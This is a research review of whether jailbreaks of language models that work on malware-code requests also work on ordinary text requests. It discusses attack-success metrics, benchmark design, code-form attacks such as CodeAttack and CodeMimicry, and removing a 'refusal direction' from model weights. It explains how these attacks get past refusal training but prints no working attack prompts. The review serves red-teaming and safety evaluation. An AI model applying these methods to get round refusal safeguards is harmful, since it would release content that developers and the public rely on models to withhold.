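# Transfer of jailbreak attacks from code requests to natural-language requests

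## Jailbreaks, code requests and what transfer means

A jailbreak is an input or a setting that gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Most research on jailbreaks concerns requests for ordinary text, such as instructions for a crime or a message meant to harass someone. But people can also ask models for malicious software, such as spyware or a program that locks a victim's files for ransom, and a partly separate line of research tests how models respond to those requests. It is an open question how far the two lines of research describe the same weakness, for example whether an attack that gets a model to write malware will also get it to write a threatening letter it would otherwise refuse to write.

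### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing and code. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests, so developers add that afterwards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and the training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. If the comparisons include harmful requests, with a refusal as the preferred answer, the model learns to identify such requests as harmful and decline them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls this a refusal mechanism.

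Training can't include every harmful request in every language and format, so a model's response to a new request depends on how it generalizes from the examples it was trained on. The dispute about transfer is largely about that generalization.

In many products, developers add a second layer of defence by filtering the model's inputs or outputs. Mazeika and colleagues describe filtering as the most widely used defence in production. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may therefore fail against the full product.

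*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box jailbreak attacks, which require the model's internal weights, from black-box attacks, which require only the ability to send messages and read the replies. It sorts the black-box methods into three groups: those that place the request inside a longer prepared text, those that reword or encode it, and those that use another language model to compose the attack.

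### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it for one harmful behaviour y, one attack g and one target model f. The attack produces N test cases, x₁ to x_N. The model answers each of them, and a classifier c gives an answer 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Suppose the behaviour is writing fake product reviews and the attack produces 20 test cases. If the classifier marks 7 of the 20 answers as fake reviews, the attack success rate is 35%. Researchers then average this rate over many behaviours to get one figure for an attack on a model.

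Researchers can choose almost every part of the formula, including the classifier c. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so c is often a judge model, a second language model that classifies the first one's output as harmful or not. Li and colleagues used three judge models to grade the answers of 29 target models. On average, GPT-4o classified 45.05% of the answers as refusals, Llama 3.3 40.68%, and GPT-4o-mini 63.20%. The choice of judge can therefore make the same attack look about 20 percentage points weaker.

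Answer length also affects the measured success rate. Many early studies counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked certain stock phrases of refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that under this kind of metric, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates can by itself change the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, but earlier papers had no common setting.

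An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 10% of the time on a single try works about 65% of the time if the attacker gets ten independent tries and needs only one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Either figure could be reported as the attack's success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity. This concern applies to claims about transfer because they compare two success rates.

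A model that does not refuse has not necessarily done what the attacker wanted. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to write malware and recorded several outcomes separately. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of the requests and attempted the other 86.2%. Its accuracy score, based on a judge model's assessment of whether each program had every component requested, was 65.0%. The figure from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with commercial antivirus products, was only 4.4%. GPT-4's reported failure rate could therefore be 86%, 65% or 4%, depending on the measure. Code also permits a stricter measure that has no equivalent for essays, execution-verified success, which requires the program to run in isolation and show the harmful behaviour.

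### Requests for programs and requests for text

A code request is a request for a program, and a natural-language request is a request for ordinary text, such as instructions, an essay or a slogan. The category depends on the output requested, so a plain-English request for spyware is a code request, while a request for an explanation of how spyware works is a natural-language request.

The distinction between code requests and natural-language requests is clear in most cases, but older test sets ignored it. To separate the two, Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models label 3,133 prompts from four public collections as requests for either runnable software or information. A majority vote gave 1,618 code requests and 1,515 natural-language requests. All five models agreed on 69.3% of the prompts. On the 2,488 prompts for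 which every model returned a usable label, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.876 out of a maximum of 1. It fell to 0.775 on a large set of cybersecurity prompts, where the distinction is hardest to draw.

Some of the labels look odd at first. A request to create an algorithm for spreading false information counts as a request for information, because the expected answer is an abstract procedure rather than something anyone could run. That rule seems defensible. The weaker point is that all five judges are language models and no human labelled the same prompts. The high kappa therefore reflects agreement among the models, and we don't know whether people would agree with them.

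The bank is also difficult to use for studying transfer because its code and natural-language requests differ in topic. After a final quality check, Young and Moody kept 1,554 code requests, most of them about malware and network attacks, and 388 natural-language requests, all from a single general collection that covers many kinds of harm. A model that treats the two groups differently may be responding to either the kind of output or the topic.

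The same concern applies to a result in a companion paper, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026). Using their own unpublished benchmark, Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refuse nearly all the harmful natural-language requests but considerably fewer of the code requests. The gap ranges from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model, so it would be rash to describe any gap as typical.

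### The main test sets

Three collections supply most of the relevant code requests. For *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) assembled 473 prompts covering eleven types of malicious code. They started with 392 GitHub repositories, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize what the programs did, and corrected the summaries by hand. Of the prompts, 282 describe in prose a program for the model to write. The other 191 contain malicious code for the model to complete or translate into another programming language.

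Li and colleagues built MalwareBench from 320 hand-written requests in six broad domains, including information theft and denial of service. They applied eleven existing black-box jailbreak methods to each request, producing 3,520 attack prompts. According to the abstract, models rejected 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the attack prompts. The body of the paper gives rejection rates under attack of 51.50% for coding models and 41.47% for general models, which cannot average to 39.92%. The attacks clearly lower refusal by any of these figures, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

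RedCode-Gen is the part of Guo and colleagues' benchmark that consists of requests for malware. It has 160 prompts, 20 in each of eight categories. Each prompt is an unfinished Python function with a written description of what it should do, so the request itself is written as code. GPT-4 drafted the prompts from real malware samples and human descriptions, and the researchers checked them.

AdvBench is the most reused collection of requests covering harm in general. It was released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and later researchers reuse the part that lists 520 harmful requests. Young and Moody class AdvBench as handcrafted in their review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, but according to the original paper's appendix, the researchers wrote 50 requests themselves and had an uncensored language model generate more from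 a few examples at a time. So the 520 requests probably vary less than 520 independently written ones would.

AdvBench, the standard "general" test, also mixes code requests with natural-language ones. Some of its requests are about breaking into computer systems, and when Young and Moody sorted the list, they classed 130 of the 520 requests, a quarter, as code requests. A model that writes all 130 programs and refuses all 390 natural-language requests would have an overall attack success rate of 25%, and so would a model that gives in on a quarter of the requests of each kind. Anyone who tests an attack on malware prompts, repeats it on AdvBench and reports a single average cannot tell these two models apart.

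HarmBench is broader and more deliberately designed. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful behaviours by hand. Of these, 200 are plain requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted material, 100 come with background text and 110 come with an image. Cybercrime is one of seven subject categories, which also include misinformation and harassment. Background text is useful in a test because, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), jailbreaks succeed substantially more often when they are set in a realistic story.

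These collections overlap. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a smaller set of 100 harmful behaviours, takes 18% of them from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Success on all three general sets is therefore weaker evidence than success on three independent ones. *JailbreakBench* also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics, which let researchers see whether a model refuses too much.

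The code collections, by contrast, have too little in common. Young and Moody's thirteen sets range from 100 prompts to 12,662. Some contain plain requests, and others contain requests already in jailbroken form. None reports a chance-corrected measure of how well human or machine raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. The review concludes that refusal rates from different sets measure different things and are not directly comparable. The rates also go out of date quickly. The newest models in MalwareBench, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, are now several generations behind.

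### Three things that go by the name of transfer

In most of the jailbreak literature, transfer means that an attack made for one model works on another. The AdvBench paper uses "transferable" in this sense in its title. Its attack adds a string of characters computed on some models, then tries it on others. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on code requests. They took 78 jailbreak templates from a public website, many of them written for ChatGPT, changed the name of the addressee and tried them on other models as well. They conclude that the templates remain effective beyond the GPT series. However, the average refusal rate across eleven models was higher with the templates (36.18%) than without them (28.43%), though the templates may have helped against particular models.

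Transfer between kinds of request means that an attack that works on code requests also works on natural-language requests. Unlike transfer between models, it can involve a single model. A code-form attack is separate from both kinds of transfer. It presents a harmful request as a programming task even though the wanted content is ordinary text.

The last two are easy to confuse, so a harmless example may help. A puzzle publisher trains its assistant to refuse to solve this week's crossword. One reader asks for a program that fills in the grid and gets it by claiming to work for the publisher. He then makes the same claim and asks for the answers as a plain list. If he gets the list, his attack has transferred from a code request to a natural-language request. Another reader wants only the list, but she presents her request as a programming exercise that includes the answers. If she gets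 them, a code-form attack has worked.

Either reader can succeed where the other fails. Perhaps the publisher's training covered crossword requests in prose but not programming tasks. Then the programming exercise works, and the man gets his program but not a list, because his claim to be staff had no effect and he got the program simply by asking for one. Or perhaps the assistant gives way to anyone who claims to be staff. Then he gets both the program and the list, and we can't tell from his success whether her programming exercise would work.

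The possible combinations of attack and request fit in a small table.

| | Request for a program | Request for text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack made for code | Malware requests in the form of unfinished functions, as in RedCode-Gen | An attack from malware tests, reused on text; also code-form attacks |
| Attack made for text | General jailbreak methods on malware requests, as in MalwareBench and part of RMCBench | Ordinary jailbreak research, as on HarmBench and most of AdvBench |

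This report concerns the top right cell, transfer from code to text. That cell contains two kinds of evidence that should not be combined. A result from the bottom left cell cannot replace either kind, because it shows only that attacks transfer from text to code, and they might not transfer in the other direction.

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline. If an attack succeeds on 30% of text requests, but the same model complies with 28% of them without the attack, hardly anything has transferred. A convincing test would run the same attack on code and text requests, using the same model, the same judge and ideally the same topic. It would also report how often each request succeeds without the attack.

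### Three views

Research findings point to three different accounts of what should happen in that top right cell. The first is mismatched generalization, the hypothesis that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. Guo and colleagues suggest something like it when they attribute low refusal on RedCode-Gen partly to thin coverage of code formats in safety training. A rival account holds that a single mechanism produces refusal for all requests, as the title of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) claims, so an attack that disables it for programs should also disable it for text. The third is that topic and company policy determine most of what gets through, whatever the form of the output. *JailbreakBench* gives this account some support by acknowledging that providers might disagree about whether a model should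 refuse some of the requests in the set.

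## The view that safety training does not reach code

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of code, while the examples that teach refusal are, as far as outsiders can tell, mostly conversations. If mismatched generalization is right, a model might therefore refuse a request in ordinary English but fulfil the same request when it is written as a program to complete. Several teams have based attacks on this idea, and some work very well.

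### The hypothesis before code

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set up a request so that refusing means disobeying another instruction. The second is mismatched generalization, which the paper attributes to pretraining data being far larger and more varied than safety data.

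"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" uses encoded text as its main example. It tested 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, written in Base64 with instructions to answer in Base64, and the results were labelled by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, compared with 3% and 0% for the same requests in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them, so GPT-4 was less safe on this test despite being more capable.

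The example that introduced the hypothesis supports it a little less clearly than it seems to, because unfamiliar input alone had little effect. When only the request was encoded and the answer could be in plain English, the success rate fell to 9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because safety training would have to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also admitted that their confirmation was indirect, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their safety training data. The same limitation applies to the later work on code. Researchers infer from the success of code-form attacks that the safety data contains little code, and then use that lack of code to explain why the attacks succeed.

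*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of overfitting: a model trained on relatively little safety data may learn to refuse the patterns it saw in training and miss the same harm in another form.

### CodeAttack

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) thought encoded text was too easy a test. It looks strange to people, but to a model it may still be close to the original sentence. Code is further from the original, and models have seen a great deal of it. The paper's code-form attack, also called CodeAttack, turns a harmful request into a program for the model to complete, so that the answer appears as part of the finished program.

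They offered two hypotheses about why the attack works. The first is that safety training applies less to inputs that look less like natural language. The second is that training on code rewards a model for completing whatever program it is given, and this bias towards completion may outweigh refusal. Under the first hypothesis, nothing in the input triggers refusal, whereas under the second, the input may trigger refusal but the completion bias overrides it. The second is therefore closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalization.

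The main experiment used all 520 AdvBench requests and eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama-2 families, with one attempt per request. GPT-4 judged the responses and agreed with a majority vote of human raters 95% of the time. Ren and colleagues tried three variants of the attack, which differ in how far the encoded request departs from a normal sentence. Average success rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the requests became less like normal sentences. Ren and colleagues claim in the abstract that the attack succeeds more than 80% of the time on all models, but that figure uses the best variant for each model, and the best result for one version of GPT-4 is exactly 80%.

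The three averages suggest a steady effect of distance, but success rose at each step on only three of the eight models, Claude-2 and the two versions of GPT-4. On one of the GPT-4 versions, it went from 12% to 81%. On both Llama-2 models it peaked at the middle variant, and on GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama it was lower at the end than at the start. Ren and colleagues attribute the declines to weaker models, which often misread the most heavily encoded requests and answered the wrong question. This is plausible, and *JailMeter* (2026), which retested eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models, also found that smaller models can look safer because they fail to follow complicated prompts. But this explanation lets the distance hypothesis fit either result, since a rise counts as weak safety training and a fall as weak comprehension.

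The strongest variant of CodeAttack succeeded mostly on requests for ordinary harmful text rather than code. Its average success rate was 78%, and only a quarter of the AdvBench requests are code requests. Even if it had succeeded on all of those, it would have needed to succeed on about 71% of the others to reach that average.

In smaller tests on 50 of the requests, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4-1106 (the newer of the two GPT-4 versions) and Claude-2 complied with none when no attack was used. Putting a harmless sorting program before the plain request left success at 0%. Putting it before the middle variant of CodeAttack raised success from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. So the presence of code alone does not stop the models from refusing; the request itself has to take the form of code. Ren and colleagues read the increase as evidence for the completion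 habit. It could equally be an effect of distance, or of a longer and more distracting prompt, and on GPT-4-1106 it amounts to only five requests.

The attack's success also varied with the programming language. The variant closest to ordinary prose succeeded on Claude-2 24% of the time in Python, 72% in C++ and 74% in Go. The paper attributes this to the rarity of some languages in training data, which fits Go but not C++, which the paper lists as a popular language.

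CodeLlama-70b is a version of Llama-2-70b with extra training on code. The variant of CodeAttack closest to prose succeeded 93% of the time on CodeLlama-70b and 40% on Llama-2-70b. The gap could mean that the model's coding ability had grown beyond what its safety training covered, or that the extra training had weakened refusal in general. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

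### The same requests in several forms

A better test holds the request fixed and changes only its form. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) came close to this in *EquaCode*. Their attack rewrites a harmful request as an equation to solve and places the equation inside a program. To see which part mattered, they tested 50 AdvBench requests on six models in four versions. The average success rate was 17.33% for a version that asked for the steps in plain language, 44.67% for the equation version, 65.73% for the code version, and 87.33% for the combination.

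On GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the plain-language version never worked, while the code version worked 54%, 26% and 54% of the time. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view. Liang and colleagues argue that safety data is mostly natural-language conversations, so both mathematics and code fall outside it. The equation result at least shows that code is not unique, and that the view may describe a special case of a wider limitation.

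One reason for caution is that the judge in this comparison, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the six models under attack. Another is that the paper's larger claim, that better mathematical and coding skills bring greater risk unless safety training keeps up, fits badly with one of its results. In the main experiment, the full attack had an average success rate of 78.98% over six models but only 17.88% on Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than the 70B version. A defender of the view can reply that safety training did keep up in that case, but nobody outside Meta can check this.

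### The safety generalization lag

In September 2026, two of the same researchers and a different Chen named this gap a "safety generalization lag" (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026, *CodeMimicry*). They mean that coding ability keeps improving, while safety training that developers built around natural language does not keep up. In their attack, also called CodeMimicry, a second language model writes an unfinished program around the harmful request and revises it if the target refuses, for up to five attempts.

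They compared it with ten existing methods on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. The paper calls all eight commercial, although anyone can download the Llama weights. The table gives average success for the four code-form methods and for three automated methods that rework a request in conversational language.

| Method | Form of the request | AdvBench, 50 requests | HarmBench, 70 requests |
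|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | Code | 28.25% | 19.64% |
| EquaCode | Equation and code | 78.25% | 56.96% |
| CodeChameleon | Encoded text within code | 85.00% | 71.07% |
| CodeMimicry | Code, revised after each failure | 96.25% | 96.07% |
| GPTFuzzer | Conversation | 20.00% | 24.29% |
| PAIR | Conversation | 34.25% | 41.96% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Conversation | 37.00% | 38.04% |

(The paper prints 43.47% for AutoDAN-Turbo on HarmBench. That is the average of seven models and leaves out a score of zero on Claude Sonnet 4; the figure in the table includes it.)

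Taken at face value, the AdvBench column strongly supports this view. Three of the four code-form methods score at least twice as high as any conversational method. Repeated attempts can't explain all of the difference, because PAIR and CodeMimicry were both limited to five attempts and both used DeepSeek-R1 to write their prompts. CodeMimicry succeeded 75.5% of the time on its first attempt, while PAIR reached 34.25% after five.

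Liang and colleagues also examined the internals of one of the smaller Llama models. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between code prompts that the model refused and harmless code prompts, and found that the successful attacks lay close to the harmless code. They take this as a sign that the attacks fall outside the region where refusal operates. This result is less informative than it sounds, because they sorted the prompts by whether the model refused them, so we should expect the prompts it answered to look different from the ones it refused. The direction also comes entirely from code, so the experiment does not compare refusal in code with refusal in conversation. If anything, the model refused some code prompts, and these had a clear internal signature, which suggests that safety training sometimes reaches code.

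### What should follow if the view is right

If the weakness lies in the form of a request, its subject should matter little. A hateful slogan and a burglary plan should be equally easy to extract through a programming task, provided that the model refuses both in conversation.

On this view, models can produce harmful text through code, but attacks borrowed from malware tests should not carry over to conversation. Suppose an attack gets a model to write spyware only because the model treats the whole exchange as programming. In an ordinary chat, where the request and reply are in plain text, the attack loses that feature, and its success rate should fall towards the rate for unmodified requests. Any part of the attack that does not depend on code, such as a false claim of authority, may still have some effect.

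HarmBench offers a test of the claim about subject, because Liang and colleagues drew ten requests from each of its seven categories. CodeMimicry passes easily. On seven of the eight models it failed on at most two of the 70 requests, so even in its worst category it must have succeeded on eight of ten. (The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, where it succeeded on 74%.)

The three older code-form methods fail this test. They all succeeded less often when the requests covered a wider range of subjects, while the three conversational methods gained slightly. The largest drop was for EquaCode on GPT-5-chat, which succeeded on 42 of 50 AdvBench requests (84%) but only 4 of 70 HarmBench requests (6%). The two sets differ in more than subject, but a drop this large on one model is hard to explain if code form works regardless of what the request is about. *BreakFun* (2025), which describes another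 attack that simulates running a program, also reports some variation across ten categories of harm. Most of the thirteen models it tested were highly vulnerable to requests about malware, economic harm and disinformation, and some resisted requests about physical harm or sexual content.

There is less evidence on plain text. The zero compliance with unmodified requests in the CodeAttack study and the 17% for plain-language steps in the EquaCode study both fit the prediction. But the prediction is about attacks that work on malware requests and are then repeated in conversation, and neither study tested that.

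*BreakFun* reports evidence against the distance hypothesis. Its attack keeps the program-like setting but leaves the harmful request in plain text, which should be easier to catch if the hypothesis is right. On the group of models where the attack worked best, it succeeded 89% to 100% of the time, while CodeAttack, tested with the same requests and judge, succeeded 8% to 73% of the time. The paper's explanation is that CodeAttack depends on the model to process the encoded request correctly, and the plain-text version skips that step. The completion habit fits this result better, since the model still has a program-like task to finish.

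### How far code form explains the results

CodeAttack, EquaCode and CodeChameleon all use code, but their averages on AdvBench range from 28% to 85%, so something other than code form must account for the differences. CodeAttack did worse than PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which use no code, and worse than FlipAttack, which disguises the words of a request and averaged 50.75% in the same comparison. These results don't identify the other factor, but in Liang and colleagues' ablation the wording around the code made a large difference.

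Revising the prompt also raised CodeMimicry's success rate, from 75.5% on the first attempt to 96.25% by the fifth. EquaCode, which makes only one attempt, reached 78.25%, slightly more than CodeMimicry's first-attempt rate. CodeMimicry's 96.25% therefore reflects repeated attempts and a capable model writing the prompts, as well as the use of code.

The limit of five attempts also affects the comparison with conversational methods. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks with equal numbers of calls to the target model. On a small Llama model, a single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests at the first try, more than PAIR did in ten. But conversational methods succeed more often when given more attempts. PAIR reached 78.5% on GPT-4o within 100 calls, compared with 32% in five attempts in Liang and colleagues' test. The datasets and judges differ, so the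 figures are not strictly comparable, but a short limit clearly favours attacks that work early. These results could be taken to show that code form makes a jailbreak quicker, which is a more modest claim than that safety training covers conversation and misses code.

Published success rates for CodeAttack differ widely. He and colleagues report an average of 90.7% over five models, while Liang and colleagues report 28.25%. On GPT-4o alone, the figures are 89% and 36%. This is partly because He and colleagues counted a request as jailbroken if any of eight templates succeeded. They also used LlamaGuard4 as the judge, whereas Liang and colleagues counted only answers to which GPT-5-chat gave the maximum score of ten. GPT-5-chat was also one of the models under attack, although its verdicts agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on a separate set of answers. The number of attempts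 and the way answers are judged can apparently change the result for the same attack by more than 50 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest of the older code-form methods.

The models' age may also matter, since all eight in the September 2026 comparison came out in 2024 or 2025, and *JailMeter* found that jailbreaks in general succeed less often on newer models. Even among these eight, safety training seems to reach some code. On Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant of them, CodeAttack succeeded on 4% of the AdvBench requests, EquaCode on 24% and CodeChameleon on 70%. Such different rates would be unlikely if safety training reached either no code or code in general. More likely, models learn to refuse the code forms that resemble known attacks and miss others. This fits the result Liang and colleagues got when they trained a model on examples of their own attack, whose success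 rate fell only from 90% to 62%.

Newer attacks also still use code form as one component. A combined attack by He and colleagues rewords the request, varies it at random and adds a code-style step. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls. That figure is for the whole attack, so it does not show how much the code-style step contributed.

There is little evidence on even newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured the per-attempt success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Even the strongest attack, an adaptive search over many prompts, succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts. The study grouped its attacks into adaptive search, iterative refinement, persuasion and static templates. None of these groups isolates requests in code form, so the models could still be vulnerable to them despite the low success rates.

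## The view that refusal is shared, so attacks carry over

The same network processes a request for spyware and a request for a threatening letter, and either answers or refuses each one. If it refuses all harmful requests in the same way, an attack that interferes with refusal should work on any of them, whether they ask for code or text.

On this view, a model detects different kinds of harmful requests separately, but every detection triggers the same refusal mechanism, and jailbreaks work by suppressing that mechanism. An attack that raises compliance with malware requests from 10% to 60% should then produce a similar rise for requests to write harassment or fraud. Supporting this view requires evidence both that refusal is shared and that attacks act on the shared part, because an attack could instead work by stopping the model from detecting one kind of harm.

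### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. A model represents each token of a request as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a property of the text.

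To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The candidate refusal direction is the difference of the two means:

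r = μ − ν

Every layer and position gives its own candidate. They tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

To remove the direction, they rescaled r to length 1, written r̂, and subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

They did this at every layer and every token, so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere.

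As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the harmful average is (5, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Then r = (4, 3), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The part of the harmful average along r̂ is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and removing it gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8). The part of the harmless average along r̂ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, and removing it gives (1, 2) − 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8), so the two averages are now the same.

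A request for spyware at (6, 4) moves to (0.24, −0.32), and one for a hateful slogan at (4, 5) moves to (−0.96, 1.28). Neither has any component left along the refusal direction, but the model can still tell them apart, so it can answer each one. Adding r has the opposite effect and moves the harmless average from (1, 2) to (5, 5), where the harmful average was.

The real models behaved largely as this view implies. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and removing the direction made them produce harmful answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

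Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, then tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests. Three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of the requests after the edit, compared with 7% to 9.5% before. General ability hardly changed, with scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic moving by at most 1.5 points for the largest model in each of the five families.

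The Llama-2 models fit less well, because they could still refuse after losing the direction thought to control refusal. With their default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, the edited 7B model complied with only 22.6% of requests and the 70B model with 4.4%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 79.9% and 62.9%. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content did not fully explain the difference.

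These figures, like other results on mixed test sets, combine code requests with natural-language ones, so an edit that failed just on code requests would lower the HarmBench average only slightly.

Removing a direction also requires access to the model's internals, which chat users don't have. The same paper also tested an attack that works through the prompt: an adversarial suffix, which is a string of characters that makes a model comply when placed after a harmful request. For 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, the activations lay strongly along the refusal direction, both without a suffix and with a random suffix of the same length as the adversarial one. With the adversarial suffix, they closely resembled the activations for harmless requests. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

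So at least one prompt attack reduces the same internal signal that the edit removes. This was one suffix on one small model, however, and it isn't clear that the suffix cut the wire to the bell. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If it does, the suffix may have kept the model from registering the harm in the request, which is closer to covering a detector. (According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025.)

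An Alignment Forum post, *jailbreak steering generalization*, covers a wider range of attacks. For each type of attack, the researchers took the average difference between a model's activations with and without the attack, then used it to steer the model away from complying. Steering with the difference from one group of attacks, such as those that assign the model a persona, also helped against other groups, which suggests that different attacks have partly the same effect on the model. The four models tested, from the Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT families, are all several generations old.

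### One direction or several

Researchers still use the difference-of-means method. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But there is evidence against the claim that only one direction controls refusal. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, arranged in a cone, any of which could control refusal.

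If the directions differ by topic, the view that refusal is shared is harder to defend, because an attack on the malware direction might not affect the hate-speech direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of request that models decline. These include harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and harmless ones, such as questions that leave out necessary information or ask for something the model can't do.

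They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also removed one general safety direction from Gemma 2 9B and tested the model on 47 previously refused requests from each category.

| Category | Similarity to the crime direction | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1.00 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0% |
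| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.80 | 6% |
| Requests the model can't carry out | 0.48 | 45% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 0.41 | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 34% |

The table supports a shared mechanism for harmful requests, although not for every kind of refusal. The hate-speech and crime directions have a similarity of 0.92, while two estimates of the same direction from different samples have a similarity of about 0.99, so the two directions do differ slightly. Removing one direction still ended refusal in both categories. Code is not among the eleven categories, so the table can't show whether a direction for requests for malware code would be as close to the others.

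Joad and colleagues also found that adding any of the eleven directions at high strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. They compare this to a single control knob. This is limited evidence that the directions work alike, because a model pushed hard enough to refuse nearly everything will look the same whichever direction is used. At a lower strength, the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse every harmless request, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%.

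Removing the directions one at a time gave much less consistent results. On Gemma, removing the hate-speech direction turned only one of 227 refusals into an answer, while removing the crime direction did so for 14% of them. Joad and colleagues conclude that individual directions transfer poorly. But the 227 requests included hate speech, so removing the hate-speech direction barely worked even on its own topic. This suggests a problem with how they estimated that direction, or with using it for removal, more than it suggests separate mechanisms for separate topics.

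A direction computed from a mixture of categories did better, but it is unclear by how much because the main text and appendix conflict. In the main text, removing it turned 87.1% of refusals into answers on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama and 81.1% on Gemma. The appendix lists these figures under other ways of choosing the requests. For the mixture described in the main text, the appendix gives averages of 35.0% on Qwen, 37.9% on Llama and 45.8% on Gemma.

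Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into 16,384 simpler features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. In the middle layer they studied, 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. This overlap was probably increased by using the same pool of harmless requests for ten of the categories. The shared features also include those active when a model declines an incomplete question, so they may have more to do with declining in general than with harm.

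### Attacks that carry over between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked why an attack that works on one model often works on another. They suspected that this happens because models represent text in similar ways. They applied 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. They defined an attack's strength as its average score over the ten answers and its success as its highest score.

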